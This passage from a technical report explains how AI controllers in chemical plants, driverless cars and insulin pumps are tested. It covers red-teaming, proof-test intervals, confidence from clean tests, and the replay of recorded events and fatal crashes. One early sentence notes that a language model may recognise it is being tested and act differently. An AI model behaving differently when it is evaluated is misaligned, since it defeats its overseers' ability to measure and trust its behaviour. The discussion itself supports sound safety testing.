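A red team also does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. The 18 near-collisions from 100 starting positions do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time, because the researchers picked positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the tester then tried up to 2,000 sequences from each. In a separate study of 75 million simulated encounters without an adversary, a later version had a near-collision in about one encounter in 2,800, compared with one in 2,300 for TCAS. An engineer who needs an excursion rate for the vessel's accident calculation has to get it from representative operation or random simulation. The red team contributes a list of conditions that may deserve their own scenarios in that calculation.

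Finally, a test can change the behaviour it is meant to examine. Operators who know about an exercise watch their screens more closely than usual. A learned controller may do well on a rig because the simulated probe gives cleaner readings than the real one, and a language model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently. Unannounced drills help show how operators normally behave. Engineers can add noise recorded from the real probe to the simulated readings, and compare the controller's commands on the rig with those it sends at the plant under the same conditions.

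## How often to test, and what a passed test shows

A red-team exercise tests the controller and the plant as they are at the time. Both change afterwards, so someone has to decide when to test again. Engineers can calculate when to retest idle protection equipment.

### Proof tests for idle equipment

In most years the vessel's trip is never needed, so nobody notices a rusted emergency cooling valve until a proof test or a real excursion. By contrast, operators soon notice if the ordinary cooling valve jams, because it moves all day.

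Suppose the trip develops hidden failures at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. Engineers test it every T years and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the trip works. The chance that it has broken by a time t after the test is about λt, so it climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT just before the next test. An excursion can come at any point in the interval, so the PFD is the average height of that line:

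PFD ≈ λT/2

With yearly tests this is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, the figure in the earlier accident calculation. With a test every three years it is 0.03, so the same equipment has three times the accident rate, up from one in a million years to one in about 330,000.

The formula assumes that a test finds every hidden failure and takes no time. Neither is quite true, and small departures matter:

| Testing of the trip | PFD |
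|---|---|
| Every year | 0.010 |
| Every three years | 0.030 |
| Every year, but the test misses one kind of failure in ten for 20 years | 0.029 |
| Every month, with the trip switched off for eight hours each time | 0.012 |

The third row could describe a plant where technicians check the relay but never open the valve fully. More tests can make things worse if the vessel keeps running during them, as the last row shows. The same eight hours once a year would add only 0.001.

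Testing different layers at different times also makes them less likely to be broken together. Suppose the relief valve fails at the same rate as the trip, and technicians test both on the same day each year. Both are most likely to be broken just before the test, so the chance that they are broken together averages 0.00013, instead of the 0.0001 that comes from multiplying their PFDs. Testing them six months apart lowers the average to about 0.00008 without adding any tests.

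### When to retest a learned controller

The formula works because a trip is as good as new once it has been tested and repaired, and because new faults arrive at a roughly steady rate. Neither is true of a learned controller. Its weaknesses are there from the day training ends. KataGo, for example, already had its blind spot for rings during the years it was beating people. If engineers repeat the same tests on the same controller every year, they will mostly get the same results, and halving the interval between tests will not halve the risk.

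Updates, drift and new attacks change the risk, so each should trigger a retest, as should a new feedstock, a replacement valve or an unexplained rise in takeovers. An update can replace the controller's behaviour everywhere at once, including in situations that the old version handled well. Drift moves the plant towards conditions in which an old weakness starts to matter. A new attack lets someone exploit a weakness that was harmless while nobody knew about it, even if the controller and the plant stay the same. If the controller relies on a model that a supplier hosts, the plant's contract should require the supplier to announce changes, or its operators may not know that they have a new version to test.

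CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. That may improve accuracy, but each refinement weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A plant that retrains its controller every month never has more than a month's record for the version in use. Less frequent updates are easier to justify. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, mostly assumes that systems stop learning before they enter service, because a system that keeps learning may start to behave unsafely.

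Triggers depend on someone noticing the change, so testing at fixed intervals is still a useful backstop. Engineers can base the interval on how fast the plant drifts. On the vessel, each extra second of cooling delay lowers the correct switching temperature by 0.5 °C. If the engineers set the monitor 1 °C lower than necessary, the delay can grow by two seconds before that margin is gone. If scale adds a second every six months, the margin lasts a year, so a check every six months would catch the problem in time.

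The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI must perform before the plant returns to a non-AI system. Without such a limit, a team whose retests show the controller getting slightly worse each time can always postpone the decision to switch back.

### Intervals in current rules

The nearest legal models for regular testing come from power grids, nuclear security and banking. Their authors did not have AI controllers in mind.

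The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes CIP-010, a standard that protects the control systems of the North American grid. MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standard, lists the deadlines in version 4 in *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*. Operators must look for changes to a system's approved configuration at least every 35 days. They must assess its vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, although a review on paper is enough, and the most critical systems need an active test every 36 months where this is technically feasible. Checks that take more effort are required less often, which would also suit an AI controller. A new version of CIP-010 is among the eleven revised grid standards that take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*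 (2026).

US nuclear plants face force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack force tries to get in and simulate damage to key safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates each site every three years, compared with about every eight years before September 2001, and the plants hold their own exercises in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that Congress required these evaluations at least once every three years in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

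Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will finish the current three-year cycle of tests and then observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. Plants will also get a larger part in writing the scenarios, and cybersecurity inspections will move from every two years to every three. The new inspection programme will use about half the resources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the loss of an independent test. The objection has some force even though the NRC will still approve the scenarios, because a plant that helps to design the attack and supplies the attackers knows a lot about the attack in advance. A test can therefore lose much of its value even if it is still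 held every three years.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, says that firms must test critical systems at least yearly and again after larger changes, incidents or upgrades. The most important firms also need a threat-led penetration test, a realistic attack based on intelligence about likely intruders. These firms must run one on live systems at least every three years, though the regulator can ask for more or fewer tests, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the active attack should last at least 12 weeks, and only a few people at the firm may know about it.

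| Rules | Fixed interval | Event that triggers a test |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010, version 4 | 35 days for configuration checks, 15 months for vulnerability assessments, 36 months for active tests | Changes to the approved configuration |
| Nuclear force-on-force | Three years, with the plant's own exercises in between | None fixed, but the NRC must adjust its oversight if performance declines |
| DORA | One year for critical systems, three years for threat-led tests | Larger changes, incidents and upgrades |
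| Joint AI guidance | "Regularly" | None specified for red-teaming |

DORA is the best model of the four because it combines intervals with triggers, although a chemical plant should not copy its attacks on live systems. A three-year interval alone would be far too long, because if the vessel's controller were updated monthly, 35 of every 36 versions would never undergo the full test. The joint AI guidance is weaker still, since it is voluntary and a company that red-teams its controller every five years could claim to do so regularly.

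The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties for high-risk AI, including testing before a system enters service and risk management throughout its life, but it sets no fixed interval for red-teaming. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as DLA Piper confirms. For AI in certain regulated products, which already had a later deadline, they apply from 2 August 2028. For most systems already in service by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly.

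Some controllers may fall outside the rules altogether. The amending regulation explains that an AI has no safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation. The maker of a steam-saving controller could argue that the controller has no safety function, even though its mistakes determine how often the safety trip has to act.

### What 299 clean tests show

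Suppose a trip has a PFD of 0.01. It passes one test with probability 0.99 and n independent tests with probability 0.99ⁿ. It has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row, so a run of 100 passes is only weak evidence that a trip's PFD is below 0.01. If the PFD were 0.01 or worse, the chance of passing 299 in a row would be less than 5%.

This is what engineers mean when they say that the tests support a PFD of 0.01 at 95% confidence. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the PFD is below 0.01. That chance would depend on what they believed before testing. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean tests needed is 3 divided by the PFD, so a PFD of 0.001 takes about 3,000. If one test fails, the number of tests needed to support a PFD of 0.01 rises from 299 to 473.

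At one excursion a year, it would take about three centuries to observe 299 real demands on the vessel. Companies instead pool the results of their proof tests. A hundred identical trips, each tested yearly, produce 300 results in three years. The trips have to be alike in practice, including in how they are maintained, and the tests have to resemble real demands. For example, a valve that opens during a shutdown, when the pipe is cold and clean, may still stick when the vessel is hot.

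For the AI controller, the relevant measure is how long it has run without causing an excursion. If it causes r excursions a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), so t years without one support a rate below about 3/t. The learned controller at the ENEOS plant has run for a little over four years. The published accounts don't establish that it has never caused an excursion, but even if it never has, that would support only a rate below about 0.7 a year. It would take 30 years without causing one to show that the controller is as good as the conventional figure of 0.1 a year.

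A simulator can produce thousands of failure-free years of operation in an afternoon. These years are evidence about the real plant only if the simulated disturbances are as frequent, as varied and as hard to handle as the real ones, which engineers have to establish separately.

### Failure rates too low to test

In aviation, a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined what it would take to show that software meets this target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of thumb, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Engineers can't avoid this by combining several moderately reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates, because they would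 have to show that the programs fail independently, and at such low rates that takes as much testing as the original claim.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time t without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

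t/(t + s)

After four years without a failure, the observer should give a 50% chance of another four such years and only a one in eleven chance of another 40. Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence, such as a careful development process, the record of similar products and mathematical proof, were all useful but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers underestimate this gap. They write that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming "deliver very low confidence". They also say that critical systems need different methods, because putting more effort into everyday methods will not achieve the required rates.

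The vessel's accident rate of one in a million years, or about one in ten billion hours, is well below anything Butler and Finelli thought testable. Engineers don't test that rate directly. They calculate it from an excursion rate of 0.1 a year and three PFDs of 0.1 or 0.01, each of which a long test programme can measure. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is not tested. Engineers support that assumption with separate probes, different operating principles and analysis of shared causes. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates therefore applies to the vessel too, although a relief valve and an electronic trip have much less in common than two programs written from one specification.

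### Driverless miles

Driverless cars have produced the largest public record of AI controllers at work. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if it was about the same as the human rate.

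These distances no longer seem unrealistic. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, and the total has probably passed 275 million since. But the calculation requires that no one die in those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo appears to have done nothing wrong, but the death rate for human drivers counts deaths regardless of blame, so a like-for-like comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

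Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths in their first 127 million miles, that would have been little evidence about their death rate. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25% chance of causing none. Injuries are much more common, so the same miles provide much more evidence about them. Waymo reports about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in ordinary traffic in those cities, but weaker evidence about deaths, which may happen in different kinds of crash.

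The miles also come from several generations of software. Counting only those driven since the last major update would leave far fewer, but counting them all means assuming that no update made the cars worse. A process plant has the same problem and no fleet to collect data from, because a controller trained for one distillation column may be the only one of its kind.

### Adding what engineers already know

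The figure of 299 does not reflect anything engineers knew before the first test. If the trip is a standard design with decades of good service, it seems wasteful to ignore that record. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible PFD before testing, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has good grounds for the detail in a complete prior, which needs a probability for every possible value.

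ONR's report describes a cautious alternative, conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers specify only part of their prior belief, such as "we are 80% sure that the PFD is no higher than 0.001". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

Suppose the engineers want to be 95% sure that the PFD is no higher than 0.01. The bleakest prior puts their 80% at exactly 0.001, the worst value it allows, and the other 20% just above 0.01, where a bad trip is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If θ is the initial confidence, then after n clean tests the confidence is at least

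θ × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

| Initial confidence that the PFD is no higher than 0.001 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing if it is good and none if it is weak. At 50% prior confidence, the method requires more tests than the ordinary calculation, because it assumes all the remaining doubt lies at the least favourable values of the PFD. If the engineers can say only that they are 80% sure the PFD is no higher than 0.01, no number of clean tests will raise the guaranteed confidence in that bound. In the worst case, the good and bad values are too close together for tests to separate.

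The conclusion then depends on where the 80% comes from. For a valve, it might come from the maker's records of thousands of similar valves, but for a new neural network it may be little more than the opinion of the team that trained it. Engineers must not base this prior on the same tests they later use to update it, because that would count the tests twice. The tests still have to be independent and typical of real demands, and the system must not change during testing.

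The method could help with updates, because the old version's record can support a prior for the new one. Engineers would first have to argue that the new version is probably at least as good, and they could easily be wrong, because updates can cause regressions. The method helps much less with failure rates like one in a billion hours, because nearly all of the confidence would have to come from the prior rather than the tests.

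### Why failures found by attack give no rate

All of these calculations assume that conditions arise as often in testing as in operation. A red team deliberately violates this assumption. Suppose the vessel's controller fails only under conditions that arise once in a million runs. Random testing would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of encountering them at least once, while a good adversary might find them in an afternoon. The adversary's success would show that the weakness exists, but not how often the conditions arise in operation.

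Engineers can sometimes calculate a lower limit on a failure rate if they know how likely the conditions that cause the failure are. In the earlier adaptive stress testing example, the vessel overheated after six steps of warm feed out of ten. In the simulator, that exact sequence has a probability of about 0.00000035 per run. If a run represents 20 minutes, there are about 26,000 runs a year, so this sequence alone would cause about 0.009 excursions a year. The true rate in the simulated plant can't be lower than that, but it could be much higher, since other sequences also overheat the vessel. A search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the rate.

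A failure rate becomes less meaningful when the system faces a real attacker. KataGo's results depended on whether its opponent knew about the ring attack. If an intruder learns which false readings make the vessel's controller close the valve, past excursions can't be used to predict how often this will happen next year, because that depends on how often the intruder tries.

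## Replaying recorded events from physical systems

The conditions in a recorded event have already occurred at the plant, so nobody has to argue that they could, as a red team must for the conditions it finds. But the recording shows what the plant did under whatever was controlling it at the time, and engineers usually want to know what it would have done under a different controller.

Engineers use recordings to reproduce a fault, compare a new controller's commands with the old ones, simulate how the process would respond to the new commands, or test whether changing a single factor would have changed the outcome. Each use relies more on a model of the process than the one before, so it leaves more room for error.

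### What to record

Most plants already log temperatures and valve positions. A faithful replay of the reactor vessel's AI controller needs more than that:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with synchronised times | The valve seems to open before the temperature rise that made it open |
| The controller's internal state | The controller starts the replay without the earlier readings it had on the night |
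| Software and model versions, with their settings | Engineers replay the event on a controller that someone has since retrained |
| Random seeds | A controller that makes random choices sends different commands each time |
| Commands, and what the equipment did in response | Nobody can tell a bad command from a sticking valve |
| Monitor decisions, with the threshold in force | The AI gets the credit for a rescue by the fallback |

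Power grids have some of the strictest rules for recording events. The North American standard PRC-002 requires the clocks on fault recorders to agree with universal time to within 2 milliseconds. Each recording must have at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, or 960 a second, and must begin at least two cycles before the event that triggered it.

A chemical plant can tolerate less precise clocks, but many plant archives save space by storing a new value only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount. The controller originally received the smaller fluctuations too, so a replay from the archive would give it a smoother signal. Engineers should save the inputs exactly as the controller received them, including gaps and late messages.

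Small differences in arithmetic between two versions of a control system can change what it does. Trio is open-source software that adjusts insulin pumps for people with diabetes. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, but updating it raises the same questions as updating a learned controller. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes moving Trio's dosing algorithm from one programming language to another that rounds numbers differently. One of Trio's rules leaves the pump's rate unchanged unless the new rate differs from it by more than 20%, so a tiny rounding difference near that threshold determines whether the rate changes. The two versions sometimes set rates 20% or more apart, although their formulas were mathematically identical.

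### Reproducing a fault

Engineers should first run the original controller on the recorded inputs and check that it sends the same commands as it did during the event. If it doesn't, something is missing from the recording, and they need to find out what before they draw conclusions about any other controller.

The same check can test a simulator. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulated scenes for testing driving software. The human drivers had all got through without incident, so a replay of their own driving should score well. The paper recovered 4,244 scenes from the videos but, for tests in which the software controls the car, used only the 2,201 where the human's route scored above 90 out of 100. A low score could mean that the map was wrong or that the simulator had misplaced a traffic cone, errors that would otherwise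 have been blamed on the driving software.

Grid engineers have reproduced faults this way for decades. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line. If a relay trips when it shouldn't, or fails to trip when it should, engineers load the recording, usually in the common COMTRADE file format, into a test set. The test set turns the numbers back into real currents and voltages and feeds them into the relay's terminals. Engineers can replay the fault repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. If the line has a relay at each end, two teams play back both recordings at once, using satellite clocks to synchronise the test sets.

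Playback uses the actual relay, so it also tests electronics that a software copy might leave out. Engineers must first disconnect the relay from its circuit breaker, or a successful test would cut off a working line.

### Comparing a new controller with the old one

Engineers can compare two controllers' commands in open-loop replay, or live, by running the new controller alongside the old one without letting it act. Screven and colleagues call the live method shadow execution. From March to December 2025, they ran the old and new versions of Trio's algorithm together for eight users, and the new version did not affect the doses.

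The algorithm has four parts, which ran 736,480 times in total. The two versions disagreed noticeably on 1,931 of those runs, or about 0.26%. Each time they disagreed, the software saved the complete inputs. Screven and colleagues then ran these inputs through intermediate versions that each contained only some of the bug fixes. They found that one bug, which dropped some of the pump's records, accounted for 99.7% of the differences in the calculation of how much insulin was still active in the body.

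An update can be unsafe even if the versions rarely disagree. In 95 runs, the versions disagreed about whether the user had a surplus or a shortage of active insulin, and a false shortage can lead to an overdose. A disagreement also isn't always a mistake, since engineers update a controller to change what it does. Someone who knows the process has to look at the largest differences and decide which version was right.

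Engineers at the vessel could keep every recorded disturbance and test each new version of the AI on all of them before installing it. This would catch many regressions with little effort. They should keep some of the recordings out of the training data, because a controller trained on last winter's pump failure may have learned to handle only that particular failure.

### Replay divergence

Open-loop replay becomes unreliable once the new controller's actions differ from those in the recording. Suppose that, before the vessel had a monitor, one of its two cooling pumps failed. With the valve at its ordinary setting, the temperature rose by 1 °C a minute until the operators opened the valve fully at minute 10. The temperature then began to fall by 1 °C a minute.

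| Minute | Recorded temperature | If the valve had opened fully at minute 4 | If nobody had opened the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 °C | 138 °C | 138 °C |
| 4 | 142 °C | 142 °C | 142 °C |
| 8 | 146 °C | 138 °C | 146 °C |
| 10 | 148 °C | 136 °C | 148 °C |
| 12 | 146 °C | 134 °C | 150 °C |

Suppose engineers replay this recording to a new controller, which opens the valve fully at minute 4. The recorded temperatures keep rising to 148 °C, as if the cooling had no effect. The controller might respond by shutting off the feed at minute 8, and the engineers might conclude that it ruins batches unnecessarily. In the real plant, the vessel would have been at 138 °C by then. This growing mismatch between the recording and what would have happened is replay divergence.

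The opposite error, where an unsafe controller looks safe, is more dangerous. A controller that never opens the valve still receives recorded temperatures that start to fall after minute 10, because the operators opened the valve. The vessel seems to peak at a safe 148 °C, but this controller would have let it reach 150 °C two minutes later. Engineers should therefore judge a controller in open-loop replay by its commands up to the first important difference from the recorded ones, and count a missing command as a difference.

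Relay playback mostly avoids this problem. A relay makes one decision within a fraction of a second, and its output has no effect on the line until it trips. The recording therefore suits any relay that trips at least as fast as the original. In the recording, the fault current stops when the original relay disconnects the line, so engineers test slower relays on a grid simulator that keeps the fault going. By contrast, an AI controller that adjusts a valve every few seconds can diverge from the recording almost immediately.

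Divergence can shrink over time. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* describes replays of one diabetic patient's day in which either the size of lunch or the insulin dose for it was changed to 50% or 150% of the original. The differences in blood sugar shrank over the afternoon and had almost vanished after dinner. The vessel might also settle down after a small difference, unless the difference triggers a runaway reaction.

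### Letting the process respond

A simulator for closed-loop replay can separate the disturbance from the old controller's response to it. Suppose engineers know that the ordinary valve setting cools the vessel by 1 °C a minute and a fully open valve cools it by 3 °C a minute. The recorded temperature rose by 1 °C a minute at the ordinary setting, so the reaction must have been adding 2 °C a minute. The engineers keep this heating rate in the simulation and let the new controller choose the cooling. This method gives the values in the last two columns of the table.

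Screven and colleagues do the same with blood sugar:

added glucose = change in glucose + active insulin × insulin sensitivity

Insulin lowers blood sugar, so adding its estimated effect back to the reading leaves the changes caused by everything else, including meals, exercise, stress and sensor errors. Both versions of the algorithm then receive the same added glucose, so a moderate error in the estimate affects both. This makes the comparison between them more reliable than either predicted glucose level.

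They used this method to find out whether the disagreements in the shadow runs mattered. For each of two parts of the algorithm, they took the 100 saved cases with the largest differences and simulated 24 hours from each one, using 20 different recordings of added glucose. At least 99% of the paired glucose values were close enough to make little or no clinical difference. In one of the exceptions, the old version had lost a record showing that the pump had stopped, so it counted insulin that the user never received. It later gave an extra half unit that the new version correctly left out.

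The method's weakness is that it treats the disturbance as fixed. Screven and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't predict the body's own defences against very low blood sugar, so it becomes unreliable if the two versions lead to drastically different doses. If a new controller lets the vessel get hotter than it did on the night, the reaction will speed up and add more than 2 °C a minute, so the simulation will underestimate the temperature when accuracy matters most.

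Recordings also reflect people's habits. Trio's users adjust their settings over months and may unknowingly compensate for a bug, so that fixing the bug leaves them with settings that cause overdoses. The vessel's operators may have learned to start cooling early because the old controller was slow. Replaying their actions alongside a faster controller would not show how they would act once they got used to it.

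### Recorded traffic that cannot brake

Other drivers are much harder to simulate than a cooling valve. The simplest method, log replay, makes every other vehicle repeat its recorded movements exactly. This works if the tested car drives just as the original did, but if it slows down, the recorded car behind will drive into it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much this distorts the results. They reconstructed recorded street scenes in three dimensions, so that driving software could leave the original route and still receive realistic camera and laser-scanner data. They then tested four driving models in 656 pairs of episodes. The other vehicles repeated the recording in the first episode of each pair, while in the second they followed their recorded paths and speeds but braked when something blocked them.

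With log replay, 39–47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the model. Most of these collisions were not the tested car's fault. Of those, 98% were rear-end collisions, which the tested car had rarely caused by braking sharply. Reactive traffic reduced the number of episodes with not-at-fault collisions from 195 to 9. Episodes with at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that log replay undercounts at-fault collisions.

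The four models ranked the same with both kinds of traffic, though the gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the order to be certain. Log replay may therefore still help to pick out a much better or worse model, even when the collision rates it gives are badly wrong. There is no simple way to correct those rates, because reactive traffic affects some programs more than others. Ghosh and colleagues also tried both kinds of traffic in their roadworks scenes, and reactive traffic cut one program's collision rate from 51.8% to 39.1% but left another's at 4.3%.

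Inaccurate images can also cause the tested car to make mistakes. AETHER's reconstructions get worse as the car moves away from the original route, so the system marks a moment as trustworthy only if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of that route, depending on the driving model, and within 10 degrees of the original heading. In tests with reactive traffic, about 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at trustworthy moments. Either the driving software or the simulator may have caused the rest.

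*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a simulator draws a vehicle can greatly affect whether a driving program avoids hitting it. The study tested one program in two sets of simulations in which the other vehicle made identical movements and only the quality of its image differed. The program avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs with the poorer images and in 34 with the better ones.

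A limit like AETHER's would be useful in other closed-loop replays. For the vessel, engineers could separately report results from after the simulated temperature had moved more than 5 °C from the recorded one. They would have to choose that figure by testing the simulator against other recordings.

### Realistic simulators that react badly

AETHER's reactive vehicles follow a simple braking rule, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether real drivers would behave the same way. Learned models of human driving could replace this rule. Several now reproduce recorded traffic very closely, but that doesn't show that they react sensibly to something that wasn't in the recording.

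In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car drives differently from the recording, for instance by changing lanes or slowing down. They chose changes that were physically possible and that other drivers could reasonably deal with. With log replay, at least one vehicle collided with the tested car in 83% of the scenarios. The six learned traffic models did much better, but their results varied widely. In the best three, an average of about 0.14 vehicles per scenario hit the tested car through their own fault, compared with 0.62 in the worst.

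The usual benchmark lets the traffic model control every vehicle, including the tested car, and measures how closely the result matches the recording. CATK, one of the best models on this benchmark, had 0.0095 collisions with the tested car per scenario. When something else controlled the tested car, the figure rose to 0.14, about 15 times as high. CATK matched the recordings slightly better than SMART, a similar model, but reacted slightly worse.

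This is partly because a model that controls every vehicle also sets the tested car's next move, so it can move the others out of the way. The models also learned by imitating recordings, so an unexpected move by the tested car puts them in a situation unlike their training data, where learned controllers tend to fail. Updating the model's plans more often generally helped, because the model could then respond sooner to what the tested car had done.

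A simulator should therefore pass a test of how it responds to control actions before engineers use it to judge a controller. For the vessel's simulator, they could compare its predictions with the results of small, deliberate valve changes at the real plant. A simulator can predict ordinary days very accurately even if it misrepresents the valve's effect, because the valve hardly moves on those days.

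### How far a dose can change

Engineers sometimes want to know whether changing one thing would have changed an event's outcome. Diabetes researchers have studied this question carefully, because patients often want to know what would have happened with a different dose. *ReplayBG* (Cappon, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2023) fits a model of one person's metabolism to recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then runs the same period again with a different dose or meal. Each input in the software has its own setting and comes from the recording by default, so a user can change the mealtime dose and leave the other inputs as recorded.

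A real patient can't repeat the same day with a different treatment, so real patients can't show whether ReplayBG's answer is right. Cappon and colleagues instead tested the method on 100 virtual patients from an established diabetes simulator, which could calculate the true result of each changed treatment. ReplayBG was highly accurate for the five kinds of change they tried.

How far a dose can differ from the recorded one before a replay becomes unreliable depends on the method. In a doctoral thesis, Vettoretti examined the limits of an earlier method that, like Trio's replay, treats everything except insulin as a fixed added signal. It predicted the effect of raising or lowering background insulin by 10% well, but with changes of 50%, it overestimated how long blood sugar would be too high or too low. It also underestimated how much a mealtime dose had to be cut to prevent low blood sugar.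 Later methods remain accurate over a wider range because they fit more of the model to the individual, but no single percentage limit makes every replay reliable.

A replay can also become less accurate after the recorded period. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) reports that, in an example case, ReplayBG reproduced the recorded day accurately but deviated considerably on the next. A method designed to fit its data closely may also fit peculiarities of the recorded day. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* argues that researchers should check whether such models respond plausibly to changed doses, even if their ordinary forecasts are good.

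The best test of a replay is a real experiment in which the same people try both treatments. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* reports such a test of a related method, using a trial in which patients tried two kinds of automatic insulin control. The researchers built a simulator from each patient's data under one kind of control, replayed the data with the other, and compared the results with the real ones. For one kind, the simulated patients spent 84.9% of their time in the target range, and the real ones 84.3%. For the other, the figures were 76.6% and 77.4%. But the method failed the test of equivalence for time below the range, when patients risk fainting or worse. A replay that predicts average performance well may therefore not predict dangerous extremes well enough.

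### Two studies of fatal crashes

Crash investigators ask the same kind of question about a single factor, often with much less data. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes of human-driven cars that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They worked out the cars' movements from police records, then replaced one driver in each simulation with Waymo's software.

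| Driver that Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because if the original driver was speeding or ran a red light, replacing them with software that obeys the law removes the cause of the crash before the software has to do anything difficult. The second row is a better test of how the software handles other people's mistakes. In all the cases with little change, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind. The driver behind really had failed to stop in these crashes, whereas AETHER's rear-end collisions were mostly artefacts, because the recorded driver might well have braked for a car that slowed down.

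The study also lacked a fair human comparison, because every driver it replaced had been in a fatal crash. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues added a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the road. In a set of the same reconstructed crashes, this model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a much smaller advantage than the first study suggested.

Replaying human crashes can show which of them an AI would have prevented, but not which new ones it would cause. Old police files would not have revealed that a driverless taxi might drag a pedestrian while pulling over, as one of Cruise's did. Waymo's record on real roads can include such crashes, so it has since become better evidence about overall safety than reconstructions. Reconstructions remain useful for rare events, especially because new recordings can become scarce. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025)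 note in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that the safer an automated system becomes, the fewer dangerous situations it encounters.

Investigators had far better data for the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. The investigators could establish these details, which a video would not have shown, because the car had recorded the system's internal state.

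The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever the self-driving system was in control. The remaining layer of protection was a human operator, who had been looking at a phone. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking switched on and varied how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. Varying her movements was important because the result of a single simulation might have depended on a detail of her path that nobody could know exactly. The results suggest that the braking would probably have saved her life.

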